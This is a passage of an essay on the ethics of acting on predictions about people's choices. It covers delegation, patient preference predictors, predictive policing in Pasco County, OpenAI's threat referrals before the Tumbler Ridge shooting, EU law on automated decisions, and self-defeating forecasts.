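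The grocery example also shows that losing a choice is different from losing control over it. If the shop sends Maria the perfect order without being asked and charges her card, she may keep every item and still object that the shop spent her money without permission. The shop could reply that she had signed up for the service, but not that she would have bought the same things anyway, for the reason Dworkin gave about the poker player.

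### Revising a decision and answering for it

People can also ask Maria to explain her decisions. Scanlon notes that we can reasonably ask someone why she thinks she can treat us a certain way, but it would be absurd to ask accusingly why she is so tall. A person makes a decision in response to the reasons she sees at the time, so others can ask her for those reasons, and she can ask herself whether they were good enough.

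When the system turns down the job, Maria can truthfully say that she would have refused it, and she may be able to say why. But her reasons played no part this time, because she never considered the offer. If the employer is offended, or her sister thinks she has made a terrible mistake, she has to explain a decision she didn't make.

She is also less able to change the outcome. If she had refused the offer herself because her mother was ill, she would know to write to the employer again when her mother recovered, but she can't do that if she never saw the offer.

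A better-designed system could tell her about the refusal, give its best guess at her reasons and allow her a week to reverse it. For decisions that can be undone, this restores much of what she lost by giving the decision back to her. If she reads the message and lets the refusal stand, she has made the decision herself, with the prediction as a suggestion.

### Delegation

A person delegates when she gives someone else the authority to make certain choices for her. Maria delegates her grocery shopping if she tells the shop to send a weekly order of up to 80 pounds until she cancels. The differences between delegation and predicted agreement are easiest to see when the shop has her authority but misjudges what she wants, or predicts it correctly without her authority.

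| | The shop sends what Maria would have bought | The shop sends something else |
|---|---|---|
| **Maria signed up** | She has no complaint | The shop made a mistake, but it was entitled to choose |
| **Maria never signed up** | The groceries are right, but the shop had no right to charge her | The groceries are wrong and the shop had no right to charge her |

Better prediction moves Maria from the right-hand column to the left, but only her own action can move her from the bottom row to the top.

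Delegation also solves much of the problem of who is accountable for a decision. Maria can explain why she trusted the shop, and she can be at fault for trusting it too long. She sets the limits of its authority and can withdraw that authority. This holds even if she delegates unwisely. In Ellis and Huang's experiment with lotteries, people picked the more accurate agent no more often than by chance, but an agent they picked would still have been acting on their authority.

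If the shop predicted that Maria would sign up and treated that as if she had, it would again be charging her without permission, because her predicted sign-up is only another hypothetical agreement. Asking her takes some of her time, but the shop can ask once instead of every week.

An agent can properly act on its predictions once a person has delegated the decision to it. If Maria tells an agent to buy whatever she would have bought, it follows her instructions by predicting her choice accurately.

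### The patient who cannot speak

So far Maria could always have chosen for herself. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with a patient who can't. S, a 26-year-old woman, has a cardiac arrest that leaves her with severe brain damage. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

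Acting on a prediction is easiest to defend in a case like S's. She can't decide whether to continue or appoint anybody to decide for her. She has already lost most of the value that choosing would have had for her, and the only alternatives to a prediction are other people's guesses.

When a patient can't be asked, doctors in many countries ask a surrogate, usually a close relative, for a "substituted judgment", the decision the patient would have made. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) divides this standard into a counterfactual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that the right decision is the one that matches the answer. These are close to the first two steps of the argument about Maria. Medicine already accepts a version of that argument, but only for people who can't be asked.

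Relatives are not very good at predicting what a patient would choose. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) summarise their 2006 review of 16 studies, which covered 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* Researchers asked the patients whether they would want treatments such as a ventilator in imagined situations, and separately asked the surrogates to predict the answers. The surrogates were right about 68 per cent of the time across 19,526 pairs of answers. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a more recent review, reports a median accuracy of 71 per cent, with results ranging from 33 to 100 per cent.

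*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) describes surrogates as no more reliable than chance. That is too harsh if chance means a coin toss between two answers. But as with digital twins, we also need to compare their accuracy with that of predicting the most common answer for everyone.

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a study of imagined strokes, shows why a correct prediction is not the person's own decision. In one scenario, 195 of 200 patients said they would want a drug that dissolves blood clots. Their surrogates predicted 192 of the 200 answers correctly (96 per cent), but predicting "yes" for everybody would have been right 195 times. The surrogates identified one of the five patients who would have refused the drug. Agreement beyond chance was low in this scenario and absent in another about joining a clinical trial.

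Surrogates may not predict more accurately when patients choose them or discuss treatment with them beforehand. Shalowitz and colleagues found that chosen surrogates were no more accurate than relatives assigned by law, and that prior discussion made no difference. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, describes earlier research in which such discussions made surrogates less likely to say they didn't know, without clearly making them more accurate. But the dementia review includes a 1994 study in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate.

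The finding about chosen surrogates is consistent with the distinction between authority and accuracy. A woman who names her brother as her surrogate has delegated the decision to him, perhaps because she trusts him. He keeps that authority even if a study shows that her husband predicts her answers equally well.

Surrogates may also be recommending what they think best instead of predicting what the patient would choose. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) reports on a study in which surrogates' own values and assumptions about life with dementia seemed to influence their recommendations. Some errors also arise because patients change their minds. A daughter who accurately remembers what her father said in March will be marked wrong if he says something else in June. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites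 a review in which roughly 30 per cent of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care.

### Predicting a patient's wishes from data

Shalowitz and colleagues compared surrogates with a simple rule based on surveys of what most Americans want. The rule predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1 per cent chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5 per cent of the time and the surrogates 78.4 per cent. Both figures are higher than 68 per cent, probably because these scenarios were easier. The rule used no information about the patient beyond her medical situation, yet it did as well as relatives who had known her for years.

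In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler turned this idea into a detailed proposal for a patient preference predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) describes it, researchers would survey many people about their background, values, experiences and wishes in various medical situations. A statistical model would then use the answers of people like the patient to estimate what she would want. If most young women with S's background would refuse the feeding tube, the model would predict that S would too.

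Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version in 2024. They would further train a language model on material by or about one patient, such as her emails, medical records, recorded conversations with doctors and answers to questions about treatment. Doctors and relatives could then consult this digital twin about her wishes. It might predict that S would want to continue even though most women like her would not. Where possible, the patient would agree to this in advance, and relatives with legal authority would decide how to use the answers.

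The closest thing to a test is *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), which used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. Its three models predicted whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One used demographic facts, another used information likely to be in medical records, and the third added more about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' own partners, reaching up to 70.6 per cent.

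Beating a partner's predictions matters because doctors would often ask the partner. But the figure of 70.6 per cent is hard to judge without knowing how many participants wanted resuscitation. The models were also not language models, and the participants were answering a survey about an imagined emergency.

Nobody appears to have published a test of a personalised language model on real patients' treatment preferences. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) report in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that they are still working on their prototype. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) instead gave GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 medical cases in which the patient states what matters to her, for instance that she cares more about quality of life than about living longer. It tested how models respond to values they have been told,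 whereas S's doctors need to find out what her values were.

Lacking direct tests, Earp and colleagues point to Park and colleagues' simulations of people from two-hour interviews, and write that an accuracy of about 85 per cent would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But the 85 per cent was relative to people's own consistency. The model matched 69 per cent of answers outright, which is the figure to compare with the surrogates' 68 per cent. The questions were too different for the two figures to show that models and relatives are equally good, but the figures certainly don't show that models are much better.

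Two of the Swiss researchers, Starke and Jox, had earlier worried that a personalised model would fall back on the most common views in its original training data. Earp and colleagues reply that, without tests, we can only speculate about how much this would happen. The Columbia twins give some reason to worry, since their answers were closer to the model's generic answers than to those of the people they modelled. This would most harm patients with unusual wishes, who most need a personalised prediction.

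*Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that medical records often contain too little information about the preferences of marginalised patients. Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order, partly because of cultural differences and partly because of historical mistrust. If a model's only data is that the order is missing, it can't distinguish a patient who wanted resuscitation from one who didn't trust the hospital.

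### Objections from autonomy

Stephen John and Nathaniel Sharadin argue that respecting a patient's autonomy takes more than predicting her preference accurately. On the strongest version of this view, a decision made for her should use only the reasons and evidence she would have used herself. She would never have based a refusal of a feeding tube on her age and schooling, so it seems wrong to base the decision on them now.

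Earp and colleagues reply that a model trained on S's own words avoids the worst of this problem, because it draws on what she thought and valued. That helps, but a language model uses whatever patterns improve its predictions. It could use the length of her sentences as easily as what she wrote about her grandmother's last illness, and she would not have treated sentence length as a reason either.

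Their other reply is that critics hold the system to a higher standard than they do relatives. We don't think a husband disrespects his wife if he correctly reports what she told him last month but can't explain her reasons. This is a good answer to the demand that a predictor understand the patient. But the husband is passing on something his wife said about her own treatment, while a model that infers her wishes from her shopping history has no such statement to report.

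A predictor could instead help people find what the patient said. Earp and colleagues imagine one that cites an old email in which the patient wrote that he would never want to be kept alive if he couldn't communicate, as a friend's father had been after a stroke. His family could check that the email exists, remember what was going on at the time and decide how seriously to take it. They would be relying on his words more than on the model's accuracy.

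The bioethicist Ben Schwan asked what the predictor should aim at. Earp and colleagues agree with him that it should be the patient's deeper values, even where she would have chosen something else. If fear of needles would have made a man refuse an infusion he otherwise had every reason to want, they think doctors shouldn't withhold it now.

Many people will agree about the needles, but this reasoning gives up the idea that the patient should get what she would choose. The system has to decide which of her wishes express her values and which come from fear or weakness, and other people may disagree about that. The system also becomes harder to test, because if its prediction differs from the choice a person makes, the designers could say the person was wrong.

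Patients may also care about how others decide for them. Earp and colleagues recount Jakob Mainz's argument that someone might strongly object to an algorithm inferring her wishes, however accurate it is. Others may want their family to decide, although one study found that only 21.8 per cent of patients still put family involvement first after learning that relatives often don't know what patients want. In interviews for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of using predictors, but a common theme was that surrogates should determine how the decision gets made. Some worried that hospitals might use predictions to deny expensive care.

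The best answer to Mainz is to ask people while they can still reply. If a woman says in advance that doctors should follow the predictor, or her brother, or the predictor only if her brother is unavailable, she has delegated the decision, and her doctors don't have to guess whether she would have accepted the method. Most people leave no such instructions. For someone like S, Earp and colleagues list several possibilities, including asking her relatives for permission, using only public information about her and not using the predictor at all, but don't choose between them.

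## Stopping people because of what they are expected to do

A patient preference predictor is meant to give people what they would have chosen. Pre-emption, which has the opposite aim, means stopping or restricting a person because of a prediction about what they will do. A betting company might block Maria's account because it predicts that she will lose her rent money. Police might order a man to stay away from his former partner because they predict that he will attack her.

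The betting company would be acting for Maria's own good, which is paternalism, while the police would be protecting somebody else. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may force people to do things only to prevent harm to others. He imagined a man about to step onto a bridge, unaware that it is unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because he wants to cross the river, not fall into it. But if the bridge is only risky, Mill thought the passer-by should usually warn him and let him decide.

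By this standard, the company should warn Maria rather than block her bet. She would bear the loss herself, and a prediction that she will bet isn't evidence that she misunderstands the odds or can't think clearly. The company also can't justify blocking her by saying she would agree to it, because that consent is only hypothetical.

A warning isn't enough in the other case, because the former partner never accepted the risk. But the police would be restricting a man for something he hasn't done, so whether that is justified depends largely on how often such predictions are right.

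### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose 1 in 1,000 people will commit a certain violent act, and a system checks a million people. It flags 95 per cent of those who will commit the act and clears 95 per cent of those who won't.

| | Will commit the act | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 49,950 | 50,900 |
| Cleared | 50 | 949,050 | 949,100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

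Fewer than 2 in 100 flags are right. The same calculation in probabilities is

$$P(\text{act} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.001 \times 0.95}{0.001 \times 0.95 + 0.999 \times 0.05} \approx 0.019$$

The 95 per cent figure is the chance that the system flags someone who will commit the act. A police officer needs to know the chance that someone the system has flagged will commit it, which is 1.9 per cent. The two differ so much because the harmless group is 999 times larger, so the 5 per cent of it that the system wrongly flags far outnumber the people it correctly flags.

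If 1 person in 10 committed the act, the same system would be right about 68 per cent of the people it flagged. It could therefore be useful for predicting missed loan payments but nearly useless for predicting murders. If only 1 person in 1,000 committed the act, then for half the flags to be right, the system would have to catch the same 950 people while flagging fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmless people instead of 1 in 20.

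Flags can justify a mild response even if only 2 per cent of them are correct. Sending 50,900 flagged people the number of a counselling service does little harm, but police who detained them all would lock up about 53 harmless people for every dangerous one.

### The case against deciding by prediction

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) criticise systems that use machine learning to predict an outcome for an individual and then make a decision about that person. They argue that wrong predictions are only part of the problem with these systems. One example is COMPAS, commercial software that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Their definition excludes software that sends patrols to particular neighbourhoods, because it doesn't make decisions about individuals.

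They chose eight widely used or consequential systems, including ones that predict child abuse, suicide and school dropout, and checked each against seven objections. They found at least partial evidence for every objection in every system, though some of the evidence came from similar systems because developers publish little about their own.

The most important objection to pre-emption is that an accurate prediction doesn't settle what to do. If a student is likely to leave school because her family is moving to another city, extra tutoring won't help. A defendant who is likely to miss his hearing may only need help getting to court. A risk score gives the court no reason to consider offering that help, and is much easier to use as a basis for detention. Setting higher bail can even make a defendant more likely to reoffend.

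Systems also predict what was recorded, which may not be what people care about. For example, courts want to prevent crime, but the data contain arrests. Police arrest more people where they patrol more, so a system can predict arrests accurately and still be wrong about who commits crimes. Wang and colleagues think this probably biases such systems against Black people.

When a system moves to a place where the act is rarer, a smaller share of its flags are correct. The Public Safety Assessment, another tool for American courts, draws on 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases, and Wang and colleagues report that courts there detain too many people as a result. In the example above, making the act ten times rarer would reduce the share of correct flags from 19 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000.

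Better engineering can't remove every kind of unfairness. Suppose a calibrated system sorts people into a high-risk group, where 60 per cent reoffend, and a low-risk group, where 10 per cent do. It assesses 100 people from each of two towns.

| | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| People rated high-risk | 80 | 20 |
| Harmless people rated high-risk | 32 of 50 (64%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

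A high-risk rating indicates the same chance of reoffending in both towns, but a harmless person in Town A is over six times as likely to get one as a harmless person in the other town. When two groups reoffend at different rates, no calibrated system can guarantee to wrongly flag the same share of harmless people in both.

People also need a way to challenge mistakes. Wang and colleagues cite the Dutch welfare scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused 30,000 parents of fraud and the government eventually resigned. Those parents could at least dispute claims about what they had done, but it is harder to see what evidence a person could offer against a prediction of what she will do next year.

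Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are illegitimate unless their developers can show otherwise. They have little objection to a travel agency predicting who might want a holiday, but they demand stronger justification when the consequences are severe, when the person has no alternative and when the decision imposes a burden instead of offering an opportunity. Detaining someone for a predicted crime meets all three conditions.

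But human judgement may be worse than software. A judge without software still has to guess who will reoffend, and judges can be inconsistent and biased. *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (Ægisdóttir and colleagues, 2006), cited in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025), reviewed 56 years of research and found statistical methods somewhat more accurate on average than the judgement of mental health practitioners. In one study, however, people with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS did, and so did a simple formula that used 2 facts, compared with 137 for COMPAS.

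This reply is strong for bail, where somebody has to decide what to do with each defendant. It is much weaker when nobody needs to make a prediction. Police who have no evidence of a crime can leave a person alone, so using the system should be compared with doing nothing.

### The Pasco County list

Chris Nocco became sheriff of Pasco County, Florida, in 2011 and started an "intelligence-led policing" programme intended to stop crime before it happened. In 2020, the *Tampa Bay Times* revealed that the sheriff's office made lists of people it considered likely to break the law, using their arrest histories, unspecified intelligence and its analysts' decisions. The office targeted nearly 1,000 people in five years, and at least 1 in 10 of them were under 18. It also used school grades, attendance and child welfare records to identify schoolchildren who might become criminals.

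Deputies then went looking for the people on the main list, often with no warrant or evidence of a specific crime. A former deputy described the instruction as "Make their lives miserable until they move or sue." Techdirt's *Florida Sheriff's Office Agrees To End 'Predictive Policing' Program* quotes the newspaper's account, which says deputies woke families in the middle of the night, returned repeatedly, and wrote tickets for overgrown grass and missing mailbox numbers.

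Robert Jones told FOX 13 that Pasco deputies visited his home hundreds of times between May 2015 and May 2016, and that they arrested his teenage son 16 times and Jones himself six times (*Pasco Sheriff's Office settles lawsuit over controversial data-driven policing program*). One of his arrests was over the grass and another over the house numbers on a home he was renting. The sheriff's predictive policing programme had also flagged Darlene Deegan's son, who was addicted to opioids. Reason's *Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program To Settle Lawsuit* (2024) describes how deputies visited her repeatedly for three years, demanding to know where he was, and how she ended up with 3,000 dollars in fines for minor code violations.

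The sheriff's office credited the programme with a fall in burglary and theft. The *Tampa Bay Times* found that those crimes had fallen about as much in the nearest large police jurisdictions, while violent crime had risen only in Pasco. That comparison gives little reason to think the visits worked, though it isn't an experiment.

Jones, Deegan and two other residents sued in federal court in March 2021. They said the programme violated their constitutional rights to freedom of association, due process and protection from unreasonable searches. In August 2021 Judge Steven Merryday refused to dismiss the case, a ruling their lawyers announced in *Pasco Families Win Round One in Lawsuit Challenging Predictive Policing Program* (Institute for Justice, 2021). The sheriff's office kept fighting the case, and in 2023 it denied that it had ever done predictive policing.

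The case settled in December 2024, on the eve of the trial. Perry (2024) reports that the office admitted its policy had violated the US Constitution, agreed to pay the four residents $105,000 and accepted a bar on any similar programme. The case therefore ended without a judgment on when police may act on predictions about individuals.

The Pasco list was crude, so its errors are weak evidence of how accurate a modern system would be. But better predictions would not have fixed most of what deputies did. Even if Deegan's son was certain to steal, fining his mother would not have stopped him. The visits also led to arrests, which could make the list look accurate even if it wasn't.

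### When a chatbot company sees a threat

Companies that run AI assistants have to make similar judgements from conversations. A user who asks how a school shooter got his gun may be a novelist, a frightened parent or someone planning an attack. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag ChatGPT conversations, and trained staff read them in context. The staff can ban the user, and they refer the most worrying cases for deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

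OpenAI has treated danger to the user differently. *Helping people when they need it most*, published in August 2025, said that, to protect users' privacy, the company was not referring self-harm cases to the police. OpenAI's 2026 policy is to direct those users towards help and, in rare cases, to notify a teenager's parents.

Human review should remove many false flags. Suppose reviewers checked the 50,900 flagged people in the earlier example and were also 95 per cent accurate, with errors unrelated to the system's. They would refer about 900 dangerous people and 2,500 harmless ones, so roughly one referral in four would be right. But reviewers read the same words as the system, and a convincing piece of violent fiction could mislead both. If their errors overlapped in this way, review would remove fewer false flags.

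In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a teenager's account in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that the user had described scenarios involving gun violence and that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police, according to Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. OpenAI banned the account but decided it had not seen credible and imminent planning, so it did not contact the police.

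On 10 February 2026, the user killed eight people: her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educator at the local secondary school. She was found dead at the school. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026) reports that OpenAI defended its caution, saying that an unannounced police visit can distress a young person and their family.

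Six days after that statement, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, wrote to the Canadian minister responsible for AI. O'Leary (2026) explained that the company had made its criteria more flexible over the previous months, because a user planning violence may not mention a target, a method or a time. She wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account under the new criteria. She also disclosed that the user had opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police had released the user's name.

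We know about this account because of what its owner later did. To judge fairly whether OpenAI should have called the police, we would also need to know how many other accounts looked equally alarming in June 2025 but belonged to people who never hurt anyone, and O'Leary's letter doesn't include that number. It is also unclear whether a referral would have prevented the attack, since the police had already visited the home several times over mental health concerns.

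Still, speaking up might have saved eight lives, and a needless referral would usually do far less harm. A company that counted only its false alarms would leave out its most serious mistakes, the threats it failed to report. False alarms are also easy to overlook, because a needless police visit in a small town rarely makes the news.

British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026, alleging that the company had failed to warn the police about a user's conversations that it had flagged (Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026)). The province claims that the user planned the Tumbler Ridge shooting with ChatGPT, and wants OpenAI to release the conversations and pay towards a new school and mental health services. These allegations conflict with OpenAI's account of what it saw, and outsiders can't settle the disagreement without reading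 the conversations.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised publicly for not alerting the police. By its own count, the company made over 200 referrals to the police between July and September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no breakdown of that figure. Outsiders can't tell whether 200 is too many or too few without knowing what the police found. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, and the most useful figure it could include is the share of referrals in which the police found a real danger.

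The company is also working to withhold practical information about weapons from users it predicts are under 18, even when their conversations show no sign of violent intent. If the system mistakes an adult for a teenager, that person loses access to some answers, which is a much smaller harm than a visit from the police.

### What European law allows

The European Union has two rules on decisions like these. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An automatic refusal of credit is a standard example.

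The right has three exceptions. An organisation may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. When it relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Predicted consent would not be enough, because the GDPR defines consent as something a person expresses by a statement or a clear affirmative action.

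Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it doesn't apply if trained staff read a conversation and really decide whether to call the police. A person who approves whatever the software recommends doesn't count as real human involvement, according to guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make it easier for companies to use the contract exception.

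Article 22 doesn't cover police forces when they prevent or investigate crime. A separate EU directive does, and it allows solely automated decisions that seriously harm a person only if the law authorises them and provides safeguards.

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act has banned selling or using an AI system to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a criminal offence, if the assessment is based solely on profiling the person or on their personality traits and characteristics. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of their annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

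The ban doesn't cover systems that help a human assess whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. It also doesn't cover predictions about places, or about acts that aren't crimes, such as gambling away rent money. Police systems that combine profiling with other evidence can be legal, but the Act classes them as high-risk and will require testing, record-keeping and human oversight.

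The ban might not have stopped a programme like Pasco County's. A simple points formula might not count as an AI system, and the sheriff could have argued that the list wasn't based solely on profiling because his analysts' decisions also shaped it. Similarly, a chatbot company could argue that it flagged a user for what she wrote, not for the kind of person she is. That argument is stronger when she has described a plan than when the system has inferred a danger from her tone.

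### Until she acts

Even a perfectly accurate system would face a moral objection. In *Time and Punishment* (1992), the philosopher Christopher New imagined a police officer who is certain that a driver will speed and fines him beforehand. New thought that we resist this because we doubt predictions, and that if we really knew, punishing the driver early need not be wrong. Saul Smilansky replied in *The Time to Punish* (1994) that the driver is still innocent when the officer fines him, and that respecting him as a person means leaving him the chance to remain innocent by deciding not to speed.

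This chance matters even if we know the driver won't take it, though New's defender could disagree. If you are certain that your friend will refuse a bribe, the refusal is still her own, and the same is true of a bad choice. Until the driver speeds, he has done nothing we can hold him responsible for. And no system that exists today could tell us for certain that he will speed. In the earlier example, more than 98 in 100 of the people flagged would never commit the act.

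The objection is strongest against punishment and much weaker against stopping a man who is walking towards a school with a loaded rifle. If the police wait for his final decision, they risk the children's lives. They can take the rifle without treating him as a murderer, and they are acting on what he is already doing rather than on a profile. The criminal law handles many such cases by making threats, conspiracies and attempts crimes in themselves, so that the police can respond to something a person has done.

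When a person's choice endangers herself, the possibility that she will change her mind can be a reason to stop her. In *Where Are They Now?* (1978), Richard Seiden followed up 515 people who had been stopped from jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge. About 94 per cent were still alive or had died of natural causes. Stopping them had given most of them time to choose differently, which is a better defence of paternalism than any claim that they had secretly consented to being stopped.

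The hardest cases involve a harm that is serious but not imminent. Eight months passed between OpenAI's ban and the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, long enough for someone to change her mind many times. There was also time to try responses that leave a person free, such as a visit from someone trained to talk with her or a check on whether she could get a gun. If a system's warnings lead to responses like these, it may be tolerable for the system to be wrong about most of the people it flags, but not if the warnings lead to arrests or a year of home visits by deputies.

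## How predictions change the choices they are about

A man who learns that the police expect him to attack his former partner may get help, or he may decide that he has nothing left to lose. Either way, the prediction changes what he does. A prediction can have this effect even when the person isn't told about it. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), the philosopher Michael Scriven describes an insurance agent who refuses to cover a driver with a terrible record. The agent never says that he expects another accident, but the driver can work it out, and may then drive so carefully that the agent turns out to be wrong.

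The agent's prediction is self-defeating because his response to it made it fail. A self-fulfilling prediction comes true because somebody made it or acted on it. The sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. One of his examples was a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so cause it to fail.

### When an announced prediction is accurate

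Suppose a system tells Maria how likely she is to accept a job, and she takes this into account when she decides. Let $p$ be the chance that the system announces, and $f(p)$ the chance that she accepts after hearing it. The announcement is accurate only if

$$f(p) = p$$

Whether the system can find such a value depends on how Maria responds to its predictions. The table shows her chance of accepting if she resists them a little, does the opposite, or goes along with them completely.

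| The system announces | Resists a little: $f(p) = 0.9 - 0.5p$ | Reverses: $f(p) = 1 - p$ | Goes along: $f(p) = p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 75% | 70% | 30% |
| 50% | 65% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 70% | 55% | 30% | 70% |

Suppose Maria would have a 70 per cent chance of accepting an offer if she heard no prediction. If she resists predictions a little, announcing 70 per cent lowers her chance to 55, which makes the prediction wrong. If the system announces 55 instead, her chance rises to 62.5. Announcing 62.5 brings it to about 59, and further corrections approach 60, the only prediction that is still accurate after she hears it.

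If Maria tends to do the opposite of what is predicted, the system's corrections never settle. If it announces a 70 per cent chance that she will accept, her chance becomes 30 per cent, and correcting the announcement to 30 per cent moves her chance back to 70. The only accurate announcement is 50 per cent, which is no more informative than a coin toss, even if she had been certain to accept before hearing a prediction.

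Suppose people become exactly as likely to accept an offer as a system tells them they are. The system could then pick its predictions at random, telling one person 10 per cent and the next 90 per cent, and still be perfectly calibrated. But nobody could learn from its record what these people would have done without the predictions, and a company that wanted them to accept could announce a high number.

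Two papers from 1954 showed that the endless corrections don't rule out correct public predictions about society, although people had once thought they did. Herbert Simon considered election polls, and Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) considered market prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*. Grunberg and Modigliani later recalled the old worry in *Reflexive Prediction*, a reply to a philosopher who had misread their theorem.

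Both papers use a theorem from topology, but a drawing is enough for a single probability. On a plot of $f(p)$ against $p$, with both axes running from 0 to 1, the curve starts on or above the diagonal where $f(p) = p$ and ends on or below it. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the announcement is accurate.

That proves only that an accurate announcement exists. To find it, the forecaster must know how people respond to predictions, including how much they believe them, as Palacio-Vera (2023) notes in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. This is especially hard to learn about a single person. Maria hears one announcement before she decides about this job, so nobody can observe what she would have done after hearing a different one.

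The curve may also have a jump. Scriven objected to Simon that some voters back a candidate only to show support, and switch if they hear that he will win. Suppose a candidate would get 52 per cent of the vote, but 4 per cent of voters leave him as soon as a poll puts him above 50. He then gets 48 per cent if the poll predicts a win and 52 if it doesn't, so no published figure can be right. Economic predictions can have a similar problem. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that even in a well-behaved model economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses a very narrow class of data.

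Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, nevertheless proves that accurate prediction is always possible, however people respond. Accuracy here must mean something looser than $f(p) = p$, which has no solution in the election example. It could mean accuracy on average. Suppose people accept 90 per cent of the time when they hear a prediction below 50 per cent, and 10 per cent of the time when they hear a higher one. A system that tells half of them 49 per cent and the other half 51 per cent has predicted 50 per cent on average, and 50 per cent accept, but its predictions are badly wrong for both halves. Perdomo also warns that accurate predictions of social events are often undesirable.

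Palacio-Vera finds that when nearly everyone does what they expect others to do, a public prediction that people fully believe can be correct even if no correct private prediction is possible. When a bank run is possible, for example, an official could correctly predict either that the bank will fail or that it will survive, so accuracy gives no reason to announce one rather than the other.

### A person determined to be unpredictable

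A system can avoid some of this by keeping its predictions secret, but Scriven argued that secrecy isn't always enough. Suppose Maria cares more about proving the system wrong than about the job, has all the system's information about her, and can repeat its calculations. She can then work out whether the information implies that she will accept or refuse, and do the opposite. So the information can't imply a correct prediction, however much of it the system collects.

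This claim is stronger than saying that people can choose by tossing a coin, because the system could still predict a coin toss correctly half the time. The system also can't succeed by expecting Maria to defy it and reversing its prediction, because she would work out the reversed prediction too. Scriven concluded that a choice can be unpredictable and still have a complete explanation. Something causes Maria's choice, and we could explain it afterwards, so he didn't think he had refuted determinism.

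Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found that this argument tacitly assumes Maria and the system can both finish calculating. To work out what she will do, the system has to work through her calculations, including those about the system, while she has to work through the system's calculations, including those about her. Each therefore has more to calculate when the other can calculate more.

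Suppose the system and Maria can each finish calculating only by taking more steps than the other can. If the system can do 1,000 steps and Maria 900, the system finishes and predicts her correctly. If she can do 1,100, she finishes and the system has to guess. They can't both finish, whatever their limits. For any predictor there may be a person who can escape it, and for any such person there may be a more powerful predictor who can catch them, but this doesn't show that anyone could escape every predictor. Giving Maria unlimited time doesn't help Scriven's argument either, because she might have to calculate forever if the predictor also has unlimited time.

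Lewis and Richardson's reply succeeds against the claim that some choices are unpredictable in principle. But it doesn't help a system that announces its predictions, because a contrarian who has heard the prediction doesn't need to calculate it. Scriven's argument also applies only to people who want to defy the predictor more than they want anything else at stake, which is more likely to be true of a poker player than of someone ordering groceries.

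### Giving up a sure dollar

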